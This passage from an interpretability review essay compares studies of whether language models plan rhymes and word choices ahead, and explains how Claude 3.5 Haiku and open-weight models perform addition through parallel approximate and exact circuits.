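But working backwards is clearer in the cosine case than in the poem. In the poem, "rabbit" makes "like" more probable, but many other words could also have led to "rabbit". In the cosine case, Haiku used a later result to calculate the exact value of an earlier step. If backward planning means using the representation of a later word to choose the words that lead up to it, both cases qualify. Only the poem also shows forward planning, in which the model forms the target itself.

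Both kinds of planning are a problem for the n-gram version of the retrieval view, which has no obvious place for a target that the model writes towards and that researchers can replace to change what it writes. Chollet's version fits the evidence better, as it did with Dallas, because a comparison ending in a noun could be a stored template with "rabbit" filling the empty slot.

The plans are also small, a single word in one case and a number in the other. Haiku seems to hold alternative endings by activating a separate set of features for each. Lindsey and colleagues doubt this could work for more complex plans, because a model can't have a ready-made feature for every plan it might need. They presume features combine to represent such plans, but they don't know how.

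## Tests of rhyme planning in open-weight models

The rabbit couplet comes from a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic have had to look for the same behaviour in open-weight models. Four groups have published detailed attempts since August 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group calls this kind of planning universal, while another gave the couplet's carrot line to a small model and found no planning. This is partly because they tested different models and partly because they meant different things by planning.

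### What a plan has to do

Hanna and Ameisen set out a two-part definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans for a later word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word further ahead than the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

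In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation might stop it from producing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because Austin plays no part in choosing the word before it, which would be "is" whatever the capital was.

Much of the earlier research tested neither condition. Researchers trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and some treated success as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about probes that reveal the options open to a model. Such a probe may succeed because the model has worked out where each option leads,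 because the model only encodes facts about the situation, or because the probe has learned to reconstruct the answer itself.

Hanna and Ameisen show that a probe can predict a word the model will write later from activations that have little effect on which word it writes. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The task also required little preparation for a particular animal. One story continued with "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives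 fit many other animals.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Backward planning is easiest to test when the form of one word depends on the next. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", and it can't reliably choose "an" over "a" without some idea of the noun. In another task, the verb depended on the number after it. If there were 5 dogs and 4 left, the model should continue "now there" with "is" rather than "are", because 1 dog remains.

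The models tested came in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually chose "a" when it was correct, but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models chose it every time. Only the 14B model also chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The smaller models often had the right answer but chose the wrong word before it. On the verb task, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

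In the attribution graphs for the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they fed features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers set the features for the coming noun to zero when a model had produced the right article, and multiplied them by five when it had produced the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely and multiplying made it much more likely, but neither had much effect on prompts that called for "a", which the models tend to produce anyway. Boosting the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, but far fewer of the noun features were active when these models got "an" wrong. These models seem to have the right mechanism but often fail to activate it.

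Most of the accountant features' influence on "an" must pass through other features, because the effects became much weaker when the researchers repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, leaving only direct effects. This counts against the explanation that the accountant features push directly towards "an" because the two words go together. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as one long word, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog left", where the same method worked.

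This meets the two-part definition of backward planning, but it reaches only one word ahead and doesn't extend to every similar task. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" mostly failed because the models had few features active for the coming noun. A Chinese version worked better. Chinese speakers put a measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is right. Swapping the noun features between ten prompts produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks where planning helps their predictions most.

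### Couplets in Qwen-3

For rhyme, the same researchers had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on topics from first love to wildlife, which avoids famous couplets that a model might have memorized. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme for about 60% of them. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". According to the graph, it found the rhyme as follows:

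1. At "stayed", the model represents the sound "-ayed".
2. It starts the second line with little regard to that sound.
3. As the line nears its end, features for being close to the end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention brings the "-ayed" sound forward, and the sound promotes "laid".

Interventions support the third step. When the researchers boosted the near-the-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. The researchers also suppressed the features on couplets chosen because the model had rhymed them, so the rate of rhyming started at 100%. It fell below 20% in the larger models.

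Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and adding those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme at most about 40% of the time. This is a decent result for a model that rhymes only 60% of the time without intervention, and it meets the condition for forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

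Those new words did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones, though. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish both while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to set up that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often there, but it did about equally well with both. Without steering, the model finished the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those lines had hardly committed it to the new one.

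In a small minority of couplets, however, the 14B model had features for one specific coming word, such as a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers added features like these to the openings of children's stories, the model sometimes built a phrase around the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the stories stayed coherent and contained the word, with the words before it adapted to fit.

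### Finishing the line without the first one

Maar and colleagues came to a much more positive conclusion using simpler tools. They tested 23 models from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Instead of looking for features, they averaged the model's activations over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme and over 85 lines that ended in another. To move a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added this vector at a single token and layer:

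v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Gemma-2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The words "Bathed in a golden" set up "light" well. To find out how often the models' lines set up their final word like this, Maar and colleagues took the second lines the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the same model to supply the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has nothing to rhyme with, so if it still supplies "trick", the rest of the line must have pointed to that word.

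Every model recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. The models recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as often as they recovered the original from ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

The steered lines are better evidence than the unsteered ones. Without steering, a second line might lead to "sing" just because the first line was about a bird. With steering, the first line still mentions a wing but the second leads to "light", so the topic of the first line can't be the reason. Topic may still affect the result through the averages, since lines that end in "night" and "light" probably have a lot in common. The test also doesn't show how early the model selected its rhyme, because a model that selected "light" just before writing "golden" would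 pass too.

In a question-answering test that did not involve rhyme, the researchers steered models between pairs of answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and the article changed with the noun in all 23 models. To check whether steering changed only the small word before the answer and that word then determined the answer, they asked Gemma-3 27B how many of 7 keys remain after 4 are lost. Steering made the model say "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, it never said "1", so on this question steering must have affected the number directly as well as the verb. This question was an unusually good case, however. Across the whole test set, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9% of the time.

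### The last word and the newline

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhyme words at the newline between the two lines. Most open-weight models don't seem to use that position. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 models they tested by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

They looked for the parts of Gemma-2 9B that carry the rhyme forward, and found two attention heads that mattered a great deal. One of their examples starts with a line about a house of "reddish brick". The model originally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it preferred "enduring sun and rain". The researchers measured the model's score for "sun" minus its score for "every":

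| Condition | Score for "sun" minus score for "every" |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Steering | 5.48 |
| No steering, but both heads set to their steered activations | 4.61 |

Steering raised the difference by 8.08, and changing the two heads alone raised it by 7.21, or 89% as much. Across the four couplets the researchers analysed, changing only these heads recovered 59% to 93% of the effect. The heads attend to both the last word and the newline, so even in this model the newline isn't the only source of the rhyme. Gemma-3 27B could still plan well when the researchers blocked attention to either position alone, but not when they blocked both.

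Ma and Rui studied the newline more closely, in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so any change in how the second line ends is probably due to their sound. They ran the model on "doom", replaced its activations at one token with those from "dread", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "dread". In one success, the model wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed".

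This table shows some of the results when they replaced the activations in every layer:

| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3 27B is the only model that stands out at the newline. When the researchers changed one layer at a time, they saw the rhyme information move from the last word to the newline. In the early layers, changing the last word worked well and changing the newline did nothing. Around layer 30, the last word lost most of its influence and the newline became more influential, with its success rate peaking at 63% at layer 33. That figure comes from only five pairs of lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Steering with averages,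 as Maar and colleagues do, showed the same shift with more data.

Ma and Rui found that attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Three of these heads, when processing the newline, attend almost entirely to the last word. Changing only those three had almost no effect, but changing the top five had a large one. In the strictest test, which isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the newline, changing the five made the model produce the new rhyme 57% of the time. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. MLPs at the newline had no measurable effect, so this step seems to copy the rhyme rather than search for a word that fits it.

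Small models may store the rhyme at the newline without using it. Jacopin ran a similar replacement test on Gemma-2 2B with pairs of poems that differed in one rhyme word. The activations at the newline differed within each pair, so they held some information about that word. But swapping them in every layer changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap.

### The carrot couplet in a small model

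The negative result on the rabbit couplet comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B and features from sparse autoencoders. For them, a feature counts as planning only if it passes two tests:

- The feature must directly promote a particular word that appears later in the output.
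- Suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one of the words in between and remove the later word from the output.

Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. The features that promote "habit" only began to matter when the model was about to write the word, when they combined with features for the right sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this pattern in Haiku.

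The same model does seem to plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that it could solve and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, leaving the rest without a clear label. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python calls item 1. The correct code is `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. While the model was choosing the comma after `marks`, a feature already promoted the "1" near the end. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, without specifying how to sort.

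This is a neat example of a later token affecting punctuation, but some of the others are less convincing. In a number-sequence problem, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the final formula to a first-layer feature that is active on the word "find" in the instructions. The model seems unlikely to have worked out the formula by then. They acknowledge that some features that pass their tests promote one relevant word and nine unrelated ones, so a few of the 13 could be accidents.

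### Whether rereading is planning

Most of the conflict disappears once we look at what each group changed and what it was looking for.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they counted as planning |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Features for the rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | A new rhyme, and a line that makes it easier to reach |
| Maar and colleagues | Average activations, at the last word or the newline | A new rhyme, and a line that points to it without the first line |
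| Ma and Rui | All the activations at one token | A new rhyme, whatever happens to the words before it |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features that promote one particular later word | Changes to the next token, the words in between and the later word |

A model that rhymes probably gets the sound from the word it is rhyming with, so changing the activations at "stayed" should change the rhyme even if the model doesn't prepare the rhyme in advance. A model that retrieves the sound only when it reaches the rhyming word is not planning in any useful sense. Changing the rhyme by intervening at "stayed" is therefore weak evidence for planning, although on a literal reading it satisfies the condition for forward planning, because a representation of the sound causes a word several tokens later.

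Ma and Rui have good reason to treat the newline differently. It has no sound of its own, so the model must have put any rhyme information there. But a model could copy the sound to the newline and not use it until the end of the second line. Ma and Rui can't tell whether this happens, because their prompts supplied the first few words of that line and they measured only the rhyme. Their definition of a planning site would also include the last word of the first line in almost every model, since changing that word redirects the rhyme. The site they found is best described as the place from which a model reads its rhyme.

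A model could plan without using the newline, because attention can read the last word of the first line at any point in the second. The position therefore doesn't settle whether a model plans. In the "sun and rain" example, two heads attend to the end of the first line in time to make the model choose "sun", two words before "rain". A model that attends to the first line's ending only as it chooses the rhyme word is improvising, but one that does so earlier and picks words to suit the rhyme is planning, even if only for the last few words.

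Maar and colleagues conclude that models plan backward from a rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen mostly conclude that they don't. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering it, so the model could read the new rhyme from there whether or not the second line helped. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the second line as the only clue, so their test can detect a much weaker push towards a rhyme. They also compared the result with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the steered line did better than the original. Small models could easily pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's if they prepare for a rhyme only slightly, or only in the last two or three words.

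Nainani and colleagues are also stricter in that they look for a feature that promotes a particular word, such as "habit". A model that prepares for any word ending in "-it" would probably fail their test and pass the one used by Maar and colleagues. Gemma-2 2B can therefore count as improvising on the carrot couplet under the first test and still show signs of planning under the second. The carrot couplet is also a single example, and a model may plan only some lines.

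### The effect of size

Larger models generally do better, but the studies disagree about which ability grows. In Qwen-3, forward planning improves before backward planning does. Maar and colleagues also find stronger signs of planning in larger models, and in models trained to follow instructions. Ma and Rui find that larger models store more information about the rhyme at the newline, based on comparing a probe there with one on the first word of the next line. In Gemma-3, the newline probe did better by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and by 38 in the largest.

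Use of the newline doesn't follow model size in the same way. Gemma-2 9B uses it, but Gemma-3 12B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama do not. Nobody has explained why some models use it, though the reason could be how Google trained them. Comparisons of steering strength across models are also unreliable. When Jacopin repeated the method of Maar and colleagues, the average difference vector between rhymes was almost 30 times as long in Gemma-2 2B as in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so the same multiplier produces steering vectors of very different sizes.

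Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan late because planning takes a lot of computation and ordinary training hardly rewards it. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a badly prepared ending could lower its reward. If this is right, we would expect recent, heavily trained models to plan more than the ones in these studies, all of which are now much less capable than the best models.

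Instruction tuning seems to improve planning without creating it. Nainani and colleagues gave their coding problems to the base version of Gemma-2 2B, which has not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The planned problems might be harder, but in the number-sequence problem, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right answer.

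### What this means for Haiku

Like Haiku, Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B use the newline to carry information about a rhyme. Researchers found this without a transcoder, so this part of the Haiku finding is unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's tools.

Tests on open-weight models give less support to the idea that a model chooses a particular word as early as the newline. In these models, the newline seems to encode mainly the rhyme sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line's ending between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could shift a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B. Injecting a particular word worked in 70% of Haiku's poems, so Haiku may be more capable at this. But no open-weight study has yet reproduced the whole process, in which a model chooses a particular word at the newline and then writes the line around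 it.

Maar and colleagues add that the Haiku study did not analyse the last word of the first line. That is a little too strong, since the main path in the graph begins with features on that word, "it". But when Lindsey and colleagues moved their intervention from token to token, they used features for whole words. The test showed that the newline was the place to inject "green", but not that Haiku gets its rhyme sound only from there. Haiku may also look back at "it" while writing the second line, as the Gemma models do. This would help to explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in half of the poems. In those, Haiku could be looking up the rhyme near the end of the line, as Qwen-3 does.

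The best evidence that Haiku plans backwards is still a single line, which changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The Qwen-3 results show that steering can change the middle of a line without making it suit the new ending. It would be fairer to test many poems by deleting the first line and the last word, then asking the model to fill the gap. Without steering, this test needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could also try it on closed models.

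## Adding 36 and 59 by an approximate and an exact path

Features used in addition are easier to interpret than a feature such as "rabbit", which nobody can check against every text in which it might be active. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b each from 0 to 99, and recorded which features were active at the equals sign.

They drew the results for each feature as an operand plot. This is a square grid with a along one side, b along the other and one cell for each sum, coloured by how active the feature is. A few shapes come up repeatedly:

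- A single row or column means that the feature responds to one particular number, such as 36. Stripes ten cells apart mean that it responds to a last digit.
- A diagonal line means that it responds to the sum, because all the pairs that add up to 95 lie on one diagonal. A broad diagonal band means that it responds to sums of roughly a certain size.
- A regular grid of dots means that it responds to a combination of last digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

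The plot shows every two-digit addition problem on which the feature is active, whereas the label "Texas" is based on a sample of texts.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the attribution graph, it gets there along paths that run side by side:

- The approximate path starts with features for the rough size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92.
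- The exact path deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision, so "approximate" refers to several features that differ in precision.

Identifying the sum takes both kinds of information, because many sums end in 5 and many are close to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

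This also explains how Haiku can add without carrying. In the method taught at school, 6 + 9 = 15 puts a 5 in the units column and carries a 1 to the tens column. Haiku's estimate of the whole sum already includes that extra ten, so it doesn't need a separate step to carry it.

The same pattern appears in other sums and in the researchers' small 18-layer model as well as in Haiku. The researchers also looked at the fixed connection strengths between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the operand plots of the features they connect, and they formed a more general version of the same circuit. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

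### Why one feature can't detect a sum

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in an addition table. Haiku needs them because no single feature can take the two numbers as input and activate when they add up to 5.

A feature that reads the numbers directly gets a contribution u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. Its total input, with a constant c, is:

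input(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

The feature is active when this exceeds its threshold, θ. A feature for sums of 5 has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

u(1) + v(4) + c > θ
u(2) + v(3) + c > θ

Adding these together and regrouping the terms gives:

[u(1) + v(3) + c] + [u(2) + v(4) + c] > 2θ

The brackets now contain the feature's inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If these inputs total more than 2θ, at least one must be more than θ. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 4 = 6, or both. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

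This constraint is not a problem for a lookup-table feature, which only has to detect one pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9. If the feature is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, the constraint requires it to be active for 36 + 29 or 16 + 59 as well. Those sums have the same last digits, so the feature is still correct. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then combine the lookup features for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on.

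The constraint applies to the transcoder's features regardless of what happens inside the model it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues say it also applies to Haiku's own neurons, because features and neurons both sum their inputs before applying a nonlinear function.

### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the two paths in Haiku itself, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and looked at the rest. Suppressing either last-digit feature on the input weakened the whole exact path and left most of the approximate path intact. Suppressing the features for rough size did the opposite. As with Dallas, the changes in Haiku's answer are more informative than those in the features:

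| Suppressed group | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 98 but not the 91. Once the 6 was suppressed, Haiku could have added 9 to itself, got 18, and kept the 8. But the same method would give 92 when the 9 was suppressed, because 6 plus 6 is 12. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt, which seems right, particularly as nothing in the graph explains why Haiku would replace a missing digit with a copy of the other one.

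The two paths are real enough, but the 98 also shows that the approximate one contributes more than an estimate near 92. That estimate and a final digit of 8 should together have produced 88, which is closer to 92. Ameisen and colleagues say that other signals about size preserved the 9 in the tens place. These might include Haiku's features for numbers that start with particular digits.

The tests show that Haiku handles the last digit and the size of the sum separately, and that each affects the answer. They leave open whether researchers can predict which wrong digit Haiku will give when they damage the exact path.

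### Volume 36 of a journal

A swap gives a much cleaner result, in a text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was often active in lists of academic references. One of these lists cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year next.

*Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. Volume 36 is therefore from 1995, and the last digits to add are again 9 and 6. In the graph for this citation, five features from the plain arithmetic graphs combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

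The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should now end in 8, and Haiku changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the 98 in the table because the digit follows from the inserted feature and didn't have to be explained afterwards. It also makes it hard to argue that Haiku was only recalling the citation. Its training data may well include volume 36 of *Polymer* next to 1995, but memorizing that pair wouldn't explain the change to 1998.

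The same feature was active in two other places:

- In an old table of astronomical measurements, one measurement started at minute 6. Earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Haiku expected this one to end at minute 45.
- In a business table, costs rose by about $9,000 a row. The next figure after $26,880 was $35,820, so the thousands went from a 6 to a 5.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature's causal role only in the journal case. In all of these texts, Haiku must first determine that it should add and which numbers to use, but the researchers do not explain how it does this.

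Haiku can apparently use the same addition circuit for both final and intermediate answers. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9", but together with features for the type of expression, they also feed a further step that uses the 9 in the multiplication. This evidence comes from a graph that wasn't tested with an intervention, although the later experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 also found intermediate results in a calculation of this kind.

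### Haiku's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their attribution graph for the answer 95 in this conversation showed the same features as before and no carrying.

Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the rest describes how people do the sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, most of which come from people who carried the 1. The circuit that does the adding developed because it gave correct answers, and that process didn't require the model to be able to describe it.

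*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also notes that a model produces its explanation in a later forward pass, with the answer already in front of it. This later computation need not use whatever produced the answer. The model could reconstruct a plausible method from "36+59" and "95", and the explanation would read the same. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can teach models to describe their own internal mechanisms.

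Haiku's false explanation isn't evidence against the claim that it computed the sum. If anything, the retrieval view fits the explanation better than it fits the addition. But the mismatch between the explanation and the computation means that asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out.

### A bag of heuristics

Other researchers had been studying addition in open-weight models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the earlier work into studies that found algorithms and studies that found heuristics, which are simple rules that each cover some of the cases.

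The main paper arguing that language models do arithmetic with heuristics is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). The operand plots are based on its heatmaps of neurons. The researchers studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3 and the older GPT-J, and found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get most arithmetic right. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron that responds to 226 − 68 does so whenever the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, and the model answers 158 because many neurons raise that number's score.

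The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Llama 3 8B had more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for the ones it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

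"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. It also tracks one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training and finds that the heuristics build up gradually, with no switch of method like the one in the small modular addition network.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with this account. Many of Haiku's features are heuristics in the same sense, each pushing the output towards numbers that fit its own pattern. The graph adds the connections between them. Features for the inputs feed lookup tables, which feed features for the sum, so the heuristics have an order, although the word "bag" suggests they don't.

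### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a conclusion that sounds incompatible with that of Nikankin and colleagues. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

They found that a model represents a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 2πa/T, so counting up by T brings the hand back to where it started. The full representation is:

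helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix that places these nine numbers in the residual stream. To add, the model turns each hand by the angle for a and then by the angle for b. For 36 + 59, the hands end up like this:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
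| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is around 95 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are so close together that a slightly inaccurate hand could point to 94 or 96. The small circles remove that uncertainty. This closely resembles Haiku's split between an approximate and an exact path, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method. They also found important features that don't fit on any circle, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

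Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing a number in a prompt, then replacing the model's activations for it with the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the real activations for the original number. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. The helix fit some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5.

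However, they couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

This is a large gap, because that step is the addition. The evidence describes the step's inputs and outputs well, but a set of lookup tables in between could produce the same result.

### Twenty-eight neurons

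*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although a model could also answer by moving six places round a circle of twelve months.

The researchers confirmed this by moving activations between tasks. When they put the activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14. For questions about months that Llama got wrong, the activations still produced the right sum 63% of the time, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

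Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

This largely reconciles the two accounts. One neuron in the period-5 group, for example, combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for adding a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like a heuristic, or one entry in a small addition table. But each neuron in the group also contributes an arrow on the period-5 circle, and the sum of these arrows points to the right answer. So the heuristics may be how the model carries out the rotation in the clock account.

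The match isn't perfect. For ordinary addition, all 28 neurons responded to both numbers in a more mixed way, which is harder to interpret as a table entry. The result also comes from only one layer of one model.

Llama's neurons can also multiply two signals, which Haiku's features can't. The proof about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 assumes that a feature only adds its inputs, so it doesn't apply to Llama's neurons. Suppose one signal is 1 when the first number is 1 and −1 when it is 2, and the other is 1 when the second number is 4 and −1 when it is 3. Their product is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which the parallelogram constraint rules out for features that only add. Lookup tables like Haiku's may therefore result from one kind of architecture.

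### Separate digits and uncertain carries

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several models, which bears on how models get the larger digits right. In one example, while a model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed.

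They contrast this with the Haiku account, in which one path estimates the size of the whole sum. But the success rates are modest. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they changed the units and 33% when they changed the tens, and the rates were lower in the 70B model. These tests also used only sums with no carrying. A model can treat each digit separately in such sums, because the tens digit depends only on the tens column, but it can't in 36 + 59, where the units carry a 1 into the tens.

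Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carrying directly. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing the answer from left to right. The model therefore has to allow for a carry before it has written the digits that the carry comes from. According to their analysis, it combines the exact total of the current column with an estimate of what is coming from the right:

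Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the column adds up to 5 and Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is therefore 1, the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, most of its mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, and they should be off by one. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. Like Haiku, this model combines an exact calculation with an approximate one. Finding this combination in a different model with different tools makes the Haiku result more believable, although the two models divide the calculation differently.

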